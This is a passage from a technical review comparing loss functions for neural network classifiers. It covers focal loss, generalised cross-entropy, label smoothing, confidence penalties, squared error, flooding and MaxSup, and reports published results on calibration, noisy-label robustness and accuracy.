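Focal loss did not consistently make the networks more accurate. Mukhoti and colleagues tested eleven combinations of dataset and network. Focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ had a lower test error than cross-entropy in five and a higher one in the other six, including all four on CIFAR-10. The advantage in calibration was large before temperature scaling and much smaller after it. The version with variable $\gamma$ still had a lower calibration error than cross-entropy in all eleven cases after scaling, but one difference on CIFAR-10 was only 0.02 percentage points.

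Test loss after temperature scaling is more informative. It was lower with $\gamma = 3$ than with cross-entropy in all nine image comparisons, but higher in both text comparisons. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it was 1.07 with cross-entropy and 0.87 with $\gamma = 3$, although accuracy differed by only half a point.

Komisarenko and Kull repeated part of this with five random seeds per loss. On CIFAR-100, $\gamma = 3$ lowered the scaled test loss from 0.88 to 0.81 with almost the same accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, it lowered the loss from 2.21 to 2.04 and raised accuracy from 49.9% to 51.6%. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy had the lower loss (0.16 against 0.19) and the higher accuracy (95.0% against 94.3%). The benefit beyond temperature scaling may depend on how hard the dataset is, since it disappeared on CIFAR-10, the easiest of the three.

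Mukhoti and colleagues isolated the effect on confidence using a two-parameter logistic regression, which is too small to memorise individual points. They trained it on 4,000 points after flipping 10% of the labels, once with cross-entropy and once with focal loss with $\gamma = 1$. Both losses gave the same decision boundary, so the change of loss affected only the scale of the outputs. Cross-entropy produced much larger weights, and almost all of that model's mistakes had a confidence above 90%. Mistakes under focal loss had far lower confidence.

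They also checked whether stopping cross-entropy training early would work as well. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they picked the epoch with the lowest calibration error on the validation set. This was epoch 151 for cross-entropy, with a test error of 7.34% and a calibration error of 1.69%, and epoch 257 for variable focal loss, with 5.52% and 0.85%. After all 350 epochs, focal loss had a calibration error of 1.55%, and its test error had fallen to 4.98%. Early stopping therefore lowered the cross-entropy network's accuracy by more than two points, while focal loss gave similar calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. But temperature scaling corrected the calibration of the fully trained cross-entropy network with just as little loss.

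### When focal loss leaves a model underconfident

In the same experiments, $\gamma = 3$ more than doubled the calibration error on the film reviews, from 7.37% to 16.05%. The best temperature was 0.5. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, so the model was underconfident.

Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, found the same problem on images. They compared variable focal loss with cross-entropy on ten combinations of dataset and network, averaging over three seeds. Focal loss had the higher calibration error in six, including all four on CIFAR-10. Switching from cross-entropy to focal loss raised the error from 1.99% to 5.74% for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, and from 1.62% to 7.69% for Swin-Tiny, a pretrained transformer, on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, focal loss lowered the error for three of the four networks. They describe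 focal loss as tending towards overconfidence, but the best temperature for every network trained with it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which indicates underconfidence.

Komisarenko and Kull's account can explain why these results differ from those of Mukhoti and colleagues, whose cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-10 were badly overconfident, with best temperatures of 2.2 to 2.8. Zhou and colleagues' cross-entropy networks needed temperatures of only 1.0 to 1.2, so a correction that suited the earlier networks would be too strong for them. In all six cases where focal loss made calibration worse, the cross-entropy network had a best temperature of at most 1.2. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) reports another failure, on a version of CIFAR-100, and attributes it to the network's architecture.

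Patra, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues (2022) argue in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* that focal loss reduces the confidence of many predictions that were confident and correct. This creates unnecessary work when a system acts only on predictions above some confidence, such as 95%, and sends the rest to a person. Mukhoti and colleagues' results partly counter this objection. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy gave 97% of the test images a confidence above 99%, but only 96.3% of those predictions were correct. Focal loss gave 61% of the images that much confidence, and 99.5% of those predictions were correct. After temperature scaling, the share of images above 99% confidence was 11.5% for cross-entropy and 31% for focal loss, so the focal network kept more of its confident predictions.

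Several variants of focal loss try to correct overconfidence without causing underconfidence. *AdaFocal* (2022) starts from the finding that a fixed $\gamma$ corrects some predictions but makes others underconfident. It adjusts $\gamma$ for groups of examples according to their calibration on validation data, and switches to inverse focal loss, $-(1+p)^\gamma \log p$, for groups that remain underconfident. Inverse focal loss gives more weight to well-fitted examples. Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce AdaFocal's calibration results, despite corresponding with its developers. Used alone, inverse focal loss gave a higher calibration error than cross-entropy in all ten of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) describes the choice between focal loss and its inverse as a trade-off between underconfidence and overconfidence, and proposes a loss that uses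 two logits instead.

Raising $\gamma$ far enough can also reduce accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues warned that training would fail at $\gamma \ge 7$ because the gradient almost vanishes by $p = 0.5$. Komisarenko and Kull did train networks with $\gamma = 7$. Accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points lower on CIFAR-100, but 1.0 point higher on Tiny-ImageNet.

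### Mean absolute error and wrong labels

Focal loss gives the most weight to examples that the network fits badly. These are the examples it still has to learn if the labels are correct, but if some labels are wrong, many of them are mislabelled, and fitting them means memorising mistakes. This is the most damaging kind of overfitting, because it lowers test accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot restore.

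Mean absolute error is a loss with some built-in resistance to wrong labels. For softmax outputs it equals $1 - p$, up to a factor of 2. Summed over all the labels an example could have, it always gives $\sum_k (1 - p_k) = K - 1$, whatever the prediction. Researchers call such a loss symmetric. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other classes, and let $p_c$ be the probability of the true class. The expected loss is then

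$$(1-\eta)(1-p_c) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq c}(1-p_k) = \Bigl(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Bigr)(1-p_c) + \eta$$

The noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best prediction stays the same as long as $\eta$ is below $(K-1)/K$. With ten classes, this holds when fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) credits this result to Ghosh and colleagues.

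The theorem is about an average over all the labels an image might have received, but a training set normally has only one label per image. A network that predicts every one of those labels with certainty, including the wrong ones, has a mean absolute error of zero, so the theorem does not rule out memorisation by a large network. In practice, the pull, $p(1-p)$, discourages memorisation because it is tiny when $p$ is small.

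The same small pull makes the loss hard to train with. In an untrained classifier with 100 classes, $p$ is about 0.01 for most examples, so the pull is about a hundredth of what cross-entropy would give. When Zhang and Sabuncu trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, the best test accuracy with mean absolute error was 38.29% in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven.

### Generalised cross-entropy

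Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise:

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

With $q = 1$ this is mean absolute error. As $q$ approaches zero, $p^q = e^{q \log p}$ approaches $1 + q \log p$, so the loss approaches $-\log p$. The derivative of the general loss with respect to $p$ is $-p^{q-1}$, so the gate is $p^q$ and the pull is $p^q(1-p)$. The table compares the pulls.

| $p$ | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | Generalised cross-entropy, $q = 0.7$ | Mean absolute error |
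|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.0029 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.000003 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

At $p = 0.01$, the gradient of generalised cross-entropy is 25 times smaller than that of cross-entropy, so a mislabelled example has little influence if the network confidently predicts a different class. Near $p = 1$, the two gradients are almost the same. Generalised cross-entropy therefore does not slow the growth of logits on well-fitted examples, and there is no reason to expect it to prevent the rise in test loss that focal loss reduces.

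The benefit depends on the order in which a network learns. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after replacing some labels with random ones. Under cross-entropy, the network learned patterns that also held for new images before it fitted the wrong labels. With 40% noise, the average probability it gave to the wrong labels stayed small at first and then grew quickly under cross-entropy, but stayed much lower with $q = 0.7$. Where labels were correct, raising $q$ only slowed training and reduced accuracy.

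### Results with noisy labels

In their main experiments, Zhang and Sabuncu corrupted the training and validation labels but measured test accuracy against the true labels, averaging over five runs. With 40% of labels replaced uniformly at random, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.9% for cross-entropy, 67.0% for mean absolute error and 87.1% for generalised cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 48.2%, 9.0% and 61.8%. At 80% noise, generalised cross-entropy still led cross-entropy by 64.1% to 53.8% on CIFAR-10 and by 29.2% to 18.1% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, so cross-entropy already had the benefit of early stopping.

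The advantage was less reliable when the wrong labels followed a pattern. Zhang and Sabuncu relabelled some trucks as cars, for example, and swapped some cat and dog labels. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, generalised cross-entropy scored 76.7% and cross-entropy scored 80.1%. Generalised cross-entropy was also slightly worse at every noise level on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, but it still helped on CIFAR-100. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that a network may give high confidence to a wrong label when the classes look alike. In that case $p$ is not small, and the gate cannot separate wrong labels from right ones.

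They also tried a truncated version that is constant below $p = 0.5$, so examples below that level contribute no gradient. Because almost every example starts there, they first trained on the whole dataset and then repeatedly dropped the examples that the network still fitted badly. This gave 82.3% on CIFAR-10 with 40% patterned noise.

Generalised cross-entropy may only postpone memorisation. In another test with 40% noise, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a small network for 100 epochs without random crops or flips of the images, and reported its accuracy at the last epoch. Cross-entropy scored 62.4% and generalised cross-entropy only 64.8%, while mean absolute error reached 74.3% and truncated generalised cross-entropy 79.1%. Zhang and Sabuncu say generalised cross-entropy scored poorly because the network had started to overfit long before the last epoch.

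Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, tested generalised cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 with several kinds of label noise, including real mistakes by human annotators. They too found that accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off or fell under several of these conditions as the network fitted the wrong labels. They suspect that when images of one class have different wrong labels, the network learns shared misleading features, which raise the probabilities of several wrong classes together. Their own loss therefore also compares the labelled class with each of the others.

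*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts mean absolute error with the unhinged loss and proposes a mixture of the two. The unhinged loss keeps larger gradients on examples the model already classifies correctly, so these examples can outweigh the mislabelled ones. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) compares generalised cross-entropy with symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a second term to ordinary cross-entropy. With the paper's settings, that term equals $4(1-p)$, a multiple of mean absolute error, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the given label. The term's gradient with respect to the logits vanishes as $p$ approaches zero, but the cross-entropy gradient remains at full strength, so badly fitted examples with wrong labels still influence training.

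Generalised cross-entropy can also underfit. With $q = 0.7$, its gradient with respect to the logit of the labelled class is largest at $p = 0.41$ and shrinks below that, so a difficult example with a correct label can get stuck just as a mislabelled one does. This shrinking gradient makes the loss non-convex in the logits, which Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, identify as the cause of underfitting on complex datasets. They make the loss convex by replacing the softmax with a function matched to $q$. On benchmark datasets they report strong accuracy, with faster convergence and better calibration than existing versions of the loss, especially when labels are noisy.

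## Losses with a best output short of certainty: label smoothing, confidence penalties and squared error

Focal loss and generalised cross-entropy change the size of the gradient, but for a single labelled example both are still lowest at $p = 1$. Label smoothing, the confidence penalty, squared error and a penalty on the logits all reach their minimum at finite logits. If the logit of the correct class rises past that point, the gradient changes sign and training lowers the logit.

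### Label smoothing

With smoothing strength $\alpha$, label smoothing gives class $k$ the target

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The loss is the cross-entropy against this target, $L = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k$. Since the targets still sum to one, the gradient is again the softmax output minus the target, and

$$\text{pull} = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K} - p$$

With $K = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The pull is $0.91 - p$, so the best output for one example is $p = 0.91$, where the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\log 91 \approx 4.5$. At $p = 0.99$ the pull is $-0.08$. This is eight times the size of the cross-entropy pull and in the opposite direction. The loss never falls below the entropy of the target, which is about 0.50, so a training loss near 0.5 can mean a perfect fit.

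Label smoothing is also cross-entropy with an explicit regulariser. Splitting the target into its two parts gives

$$L = (1-\alpha)(-\log p) + \alpha\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k\Bigr)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they are equal. From the uniform distribution $u$ to the prediction, it is

$$\text{KL}(u \,\Vert\, p) = \sum_k \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p_k} = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$$

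Substituting this in gives

$$L = (1-\alpha)(-\log p) + \alpha\,\text{KL}(u \,\Vert\, p) + \alpha \log K$$

The last term is a constant. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ leaves ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on distance from the uniform distribution, with weight $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or 0.11 for $\alpha = 0.1$. The penalty goes to infinity if the probability of any class goes to zero, which is why the logits stop growing so early.

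### The confidence penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, proposed a close relative that reverses the direction of the divergence. Since $\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, u) = \log K - H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction, penalising it amounts to rewarding entropy:

$$L = -\log p - \beta H$$

(Their formula for label smoothing has a minus sign in front of the divergence, which would reward distance from the uniform distribution. It should be a plus.)

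The derivative of the entropy with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k(-\log p_k - H)$. If the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, the pull simplifies to

$$\text{pull} = (1-p)\,(1 - \beta p g), \qquad g = \log\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

where $g$ is the lead of the correct logit over the others. The optimum is where $pg = 1/\beta$. For $K = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$ this gives a lead of about 10 and $p \approx 0.9996$. A weight of 0.24 would put the optimum at 0.91, as in label smoothing, and a weight of 1 would put it at only 0.48.

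The confidence penalty also corrects overshoot much more weakly than label smoothing. Its pull contains the factor $1-p$, so it approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1, whereas the pull of label smoothing approaches $-0.09$. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the penalty for certainty is bounded.

### Restraining the logits directly

The logit penalty, $L = -\log p + \beta \lVert z \rVert^2$, gives the correct logit a pull of $1 - p - 2\beta z_y$. With $K = 10$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the loss is lowest at a correct logit of 4.1 and wrong logits of $-0.46$, where $p = 0.92$. The push back keeps growing as the correct logit increases. The table compares the pulls for ten classes, assuming that the wrong logits are equal and, for the logit penalty, that all the logits average zero.

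| Loss | Best $p$ | Pull at $p = 0.5$ | At 0.9 | At 0.99 | At 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.010 | −0.080 | −0.090 |
| Confidence penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.9996 | 0.45 | 0.060 | 0.0033 | −0.00001 |
| Logit penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.021 | −0.11 | −0.21 |

Logit normalisation removes the size of the logits from the loss, so training can lower the loss only by changing their direction. Kornblith and colleagues write it as cross-entropy applied to $z / (\tau \lVert z \rVert)$, a vector of fixed length $1/\tau$. The fixed length limits the correct class's lead over the other classes to $\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$. For ten classes, this limits the correct class's probability $p$ to 0.88 when $\tau = 0.25$ and 0.9998 when $\tau = 0.1$.

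Squared error drops the softmax and compares the raw outputs with the one-hot label:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\Bigl((z_y - 1)^2 + \sum_{j \neq y} z_j^2\Bigr), \qquad \text{pull} = \frac{2}{K}(1 - z_y)$$

With squared error on the logits and $K = 10$, the pull on the correct logit is $0.2(1 - z_y)$. The best output is a correct logit of 1 and wrong logits of 0, so training lowers a correct logit of 1.5 even though 1.5 separates the classes more clearly. The softmax would turn the best output into $p = 0.23$, but that number has no meaning here because the prediction is simply the class with the largest output. If identical inputs carry different labels, the best $z_k$ is the share of them labelled $k$, so an output of 1 does represent certainty on this scale. Unlike with cross-entropy, finite weights can reach it. The Brier score that Mukhoti and colleagues tested is a squared error taken after the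 softmax, so its optimum still requires infinite logits.

### Six benchmarks

Pereyra and colleagues tested label smoothing and the confidence penalty on two image datasets, a language-modelling task, a translation task and two speech-recognition tasks. In the table, lower scores are better except for BLEU, where a higher score means more overlap with a human translation. The regularised models on CIFAR-10, Penn Treebank and TIMIT also used dropout. On MNIST, the baseline used dropout, and the other two networks used either label smoothing or the confidence penalty instead.

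| Benchmark | Baseline | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test error (%) | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, test error (%) | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| English to German without dropout, BLEU | 21.24 | 22.42 | 22.52 |
| English to German with dropout, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |
| TIMIT speech, phoneme error (%) | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
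| Wall Street Journal speech, word error (%) | 14.2 | 11.3 | 12.7 |

The speech results are the most convincing. The differences on images are small enough to be noise, since the MNIST figures each have a margin of error of 0.06 and the best CIFAR-10 result amounts to 27 fewer mistakes in 10,000. The CIFAR-10 networks were also trained without data augmentation. With augmentation, neither the confidence penalty nor other regularisers, including dropout, gave any improvement. In translation, each method added more than a point of BLEU without dropout but almost nothing with it, so the new regularisers seem to have partly the same effect as dropout.

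The Penn Treebank results are the most direct evidence about overfitting, because they are reported as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average test loss. The confidence penalty lowered that loss by about 0.05 relative to a network that already had 65% dropout. But Pereyra and colleagues give no training errors, so it is unclear whether the generalisation gap narrowed.

They kept the existing models' hyperparameters and tuned only the strength of each regulariser. The best $\alpha$ was 0.1 on the image, language-modelling and translation tasks and 0.2 on TIMIT. The best $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to 2.5 in translation, and was 1.0 on MNIST. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, but by the formula above the best output for one example was $p = 0.48$ on MNIST and 0.9996 on CIFAR-10. These results don't clearly support any particular level of confidence.

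Pereyra and colleagues also tried a penalty that applies only when the entropy is below a threshold. It seemed to speed up training, but it added a second setting to tune, and for most tasks they could match its results without the threshold. A variant of label smoothing that mixes in class frequencies instead of the uniform distribution did best on the Wall Street Journal task, with a word error rate of 11.0%.

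### Calibration, clusters and distillation

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared label smoothing with temperature scaling, and found that both reduce calibration error by similar amounts:

| Task | Cross-entropy | With temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 56-layer network | 15.0% | 2.1% ($T = 1.9$) | 2.4% ($\alpha = 0.05$) |
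| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% ($T = 1.4$) | 3.5% ($\alpha = 0.1$) |
| English to German, Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% ($T = 1.13$) | 1.9% ($\alpha = 0.1$) |

Temperature scaling gave slightly better calibration than label smoothing each time. Wang, Feng and Zhang likewise found that the calibration advantage of label smoothing disappeared once both networks had been temperature-scaled. Label smoothing had little effect on accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet and fell from 86.8% to 86.7% for a smaller network on CIFAR-10.

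In translation, label smoothing improved BLEU scores but worsened the test loss. The test loss stayed worse at every temperature tested, so too much or too little confidence cannot explain the whole increase in loss. Changing the temperature of the cross-entropy model did not raise its BLEU score to that of the smoothed model, so better calibration explains only part of the BLEU gain.

Müller and colleagues studied label smoothing by projecting the activations of the layer before the logits onto a plane through the last-layer weight vectors of three classes. With one-hot labels, each class formed a broad cluster. With label smoothing, the clusters were tight and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. This follows from the target, which gives every wrong class the same probability and so encourages activations equally far from all the wrong classes. When the three classes were two similar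 breeds of poodle and a tench (a fish), one-hot labels left some poodle pictures closer to the tench than others, while label smoothing arranged the poodles in an arc at a nearly constant distance from it.

Those differences within a class matter for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The student learns which classes a picture resembles from the relative probabilities the teacher gives to the wrong classes. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. Because the teachers also differed in dropout, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, where the teachers differed only in $\alpha$, students of smoothed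 teachers did no better than students trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes worse.

Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two logits gave about which training image the network had seen. The estimate fell during training, and it fell further with label smoothing, to slightly above $\log 2$. The value would be $\log 2$ for a network that kept only which of two classes the image belonged to.

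Label smoothing does not always damage distillation. Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025), in *Label Smoothing++*, tested seven teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The smoothed teacher produced the better student in six, for example 79.4% against 78.7% accuracy for an 18-layer student on CIFAR-100.

### Squared error in language, speech and vision

*Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) is the largest test of squared error as a classification loss. Hui and Belkin compared it with cross-entropy on 28 combinations of task and network, averaging over five random starts. Squared error did as well or better in 22, including 12 of 14 language tasks and 7 of 8 speech tasks, though at least five of the 22 were ties. The biggest gain in accuracy was on MRPC, a small dataset for recognising paraphrases in news sentences, where a recurrent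 network with convolutional layers scored 73.2% with squared error and 69.4% with cross-entropy. On Librispeech, a set of recorded audiobooks, one network's word error rate was 9.8% with squared error and 10.6% with cross-entropy.

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy with squared error (76.2%) as with cross-entropy (76.1%), but EfficientNet had lower accuracy with squared error (74.6%) than with cross-entropy (77.0%). Hui and Belkin caution against concluding that squared error suits language and speech better than vision, because most of the vision results were close and probably depend on tuning.

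They took the networks and most settings from earlier work that had tuned them for cross-entropy, which should favour cross-entropy. They did adjust the learning rate for squared error on some tasks, and removed the softmax because it seemed to hinder training. For most tasks with 42 or more classes they also rescaled the loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\Bigl(\kappa\,(z_y - M)^2 + \sum_{j \neq y} z_j^2\Bigr), \qquad \text{pull} = \frac{2\kappa}{K}(M - z_y)$$

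Rescaling helps because the pull is otherwise very small when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, the pull formula gives a correct logit of zero a pull of only 0.002 without rescaling. The ImageNet setting of $\kappa = 15$ and $M = 30$ raises this to 0.9, close to what cross-entropy gives an untrained network. On enwik8, a collection of Wikipedia text with 204 classes, squared error was used without rescaling ($\kappa = M = 1$) and did 0.8 points worse than cross-entropy.

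Hui and Belkin also trained the squared-error models for longer on some tasks, for instance 50% more steps for ResNet-50. When they gave both losses the same number of epochs, most results barely changed, but the squared-error model's word error on Librispeech rose from 9.8% to 10.3%, which removed more than half of its gain over cross-entropy.

They also measured training error, which shows whether squared error limits overfitting. The table converts all their results to error rates in per cent.

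| Task and network | Squared error: training, test | Cross-entropy: training, test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 22.3, 23.8 | 19.5, 23.9 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 24.9, 25.4 | 18.6, 23.0 |
| MRPC, recurrent and convolutional | 1.7, 26.8 | 7.5, 30.6 |
| TIMIT phonemes, attention-based | 0.9, 20.8 | 4.8, 20.8 |
| Librispeech words, recurrent | 0.8, 9.8 | 0.4, 10.6 |

On ImageNet, squared error had a much smaller generalisation gap, but only because it fitted the training set less well. With EfficientNet, it also did worse on the test images. On MRPC and TIMIT, squared error fitted the training data more closely and had the larger gap, yet its test error was equal or lower. A finite target therefore doesn't stop a network from fitting its training set, and these results give no consistent sign that squared error works by preventing overfitting.

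The case for squared error is stronger for calibration. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, replaced the one-hot labels with $K$ points spread as far apart as possible on a sphere, one for each class. They recovered the probability of class $k$ from the network's output $f$ and the class point $v_k$ as

$$p_k = \frac{(K-1)\,f \cdot v_k + 1}{K}$$

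On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network had a calibration error of 0.97% and an accuracy of 95.0% with squared error, compared with 2.8% and 95.2% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, a 50-layer network had a calibration error of 6.8% with squared error and 9.4% with cross-entropy, but its accuracy was 0.9 points lower with squared error. A wide network was more accurate with squared error on both datasets, by 1.1 and 1.8 points. Hu and colleagues also prove that very wide two-layer networks trained with squared error and a weight penalty recover the true class probabilities as the dataset grows. Cross-entropy cannot do so if the logits are bounded, because bounded logits cannot express probabilities close enough to 0 or 1.

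### Flooding

Instead of changing the best output for each example, one can hold the average training loss at a chosen level. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, call this flooding. If $J$ is the average loss over a batch of examples and $b$ is the flood level, training minimises

$$\tilde{J} = |J - b| + b$$

While $J$ is above $b$, this is ordinary gradient descent. Below $b$, the gradient changes sign and the next step raises the loss, so the training loss hovers around the flood level $b$.

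Flooding differs from label smoothing in which examples it restrains. When the batch loss is below $b$, flooding pushes the correct logit down with strength $1-p$, ignoring the division by the batch size. This push is only 0.001 for an example at $p = 0.999$ but 0.5 for one at $p = 0.5$, so flooding mostly undoes the learning of poorly fitted examples. Label smoothing would push the first example's logit down by about 0.09 and the second's up by 0.41. An average loss of 0.1 on ten pictures might mean that all ten have $p = 0.905$, or that nine are almost certain and one has $p = 0.37$. Flooding sets a target for each example only when each batch contains a single example, and the target is then $p = e^{-b}$, which equals 0.91 for $b = 0.094$.

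Ishida and colleagues expect the hovering to move the network towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights matter less, and they measured an increase in flatness during this phase. A short calculation makes this plausible. Taking a step of size $\eta$ down the gradient and then one back up gives, to leading order,

$$\theta \;\to\; \theta - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

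so each pair of steps reduces the size of the gradient itself.

They report that flooding improved performance on unseen data. On CIFAR-10, the test loss started to rise and then fell again. They choose the flood level using validation data, and point out that a network can still classify every training example correctly if the level is not too high. Flooding therefore does not necessarily prevent a network from memorising wrong labels. It does control the final training loss more directly than a weight penalty. A weak penalty still lets the training loss of a large network fall almost to zero, and no simple rule links the strength of the penalty to the final loss.

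### Label smoothing and the ability to reject mistakes

Selective classification means passing low-confidence predictions to a person. How well it works depends only on whether mistakes get lower confidence than correct predictions, so a network can be well calibrated on average and still do it badly. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks on ImageNet and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, varying only $\alpha$. Label smoothing sometimes improved accuracy slightly when no predictions were rejected, but it consistently made rejection worse, especially at larger $\alpha$. To keep the error rate on accepted ImageNet pictures to at most 1%, every network trained with label smoothing had to reject almost all the pictures.

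Their explanation comes from the gradient. Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing changes the push on logit $k$ by $-\alpha(y_k - 1/K)$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, it pushes the largest logit down by 0.09 if that class matches the label and *up* by 0.01 if it does not. Averaged over the labels that such an input might have, the downward push is

$$\alpha\Bigl(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)$$

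where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong. Training thus lowers confidence most where the network is likely to be right, which moves correct predictions closer to the mistakes. A network that matched the smoothed probabilities exactly would keep the right ranking, but real networks fit some inputs much better than others.

Xia and colleagues found that dividing the logits by their norm after training repaired most of the damage. This needs no retraining, and it offsets the uneven push by lowering confidence more when the largest logit is larger. Logit normalisation during training is a different method that changes what the network learns.

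### MaxSup

The same asymmetry led Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, to change the loss itself. They write the term that label smoothing adds to cross-entropy in terms of the logits as $\alpha(z_y - \bar{z})$, where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit, and split it into two sums:

$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_j < z_y}(z_y - z_j) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_j > z_y}(z_y - z_j)$$

The first sum shrinks the lead of the correct class over lower logits. The second appears only when the network is wrong, and training lowers it by *widening* the lead of the wrong classes. MaxSup penalises the largest logit instead, whichever class it belongs to:

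$$L = -\log p + \alpha\,(z_{\max} - \bar{z})$$

When the prediction is correct, $z_{\max} = z_y$ and the gradients are the same as those of label smoothing, so the optimum is still $p = 0.91$ for ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$. When the prediction is wrong, the upward push on the labelled logit rises from $0.91 - p$ to $1.01 - p$, and the highest wrong logit gets an extra downward push of 0.09.

Zhou and colleagues report that ResNet-50 reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet with cross-entropy, 76.6% with the confidence penalty, 76.7% with the logit penalty, 76.9% with label smoothing and 77.7% with MaxSup. Logit normalisation reached 74.3%, but with default settings, and Kornblith and colleagues found it more accurate than cross-entropy after tuning. The cross-entropy baseline may also be weak, since a 101-layer network trained with cross-entropy reached 76.0%, less than the 50-layer network.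 On CIFAR-100, MaxSup was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than label smoothing with ResNet-50.

Their explanation is less well supported than their accuracy figures. In a test with a small vision transformer, label smoothing reached 75.91%, and keeping only the first sum, with a slightly different weighting, reached 75.98%. That 0.07-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Using the second sum alone did lower accuracy, from a baseline of 74.2% to 73.6%. MaxSup reached 76.12%, so most of its small advantage over label smoothing must come from penalising the largest logit on misclassified examples, and little from dropping the second sum.

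MaxSup preserved more of the information that label smoothing removes. Zhou and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on their features. Accuracy was 81.4% for cross-entropy, 74.6% for label smoothing and 81.0% for MaxSup. With a wider search for the strength of the classifier's weight penalty, the figures were much closer, at 91.7%, 90.1% and 91.0%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, test loss was clearly lower for label smoothing (1.48) than for MaxSup (1.77) or cross-entropy (1.82), but the error rates of all three were within a percentage point.

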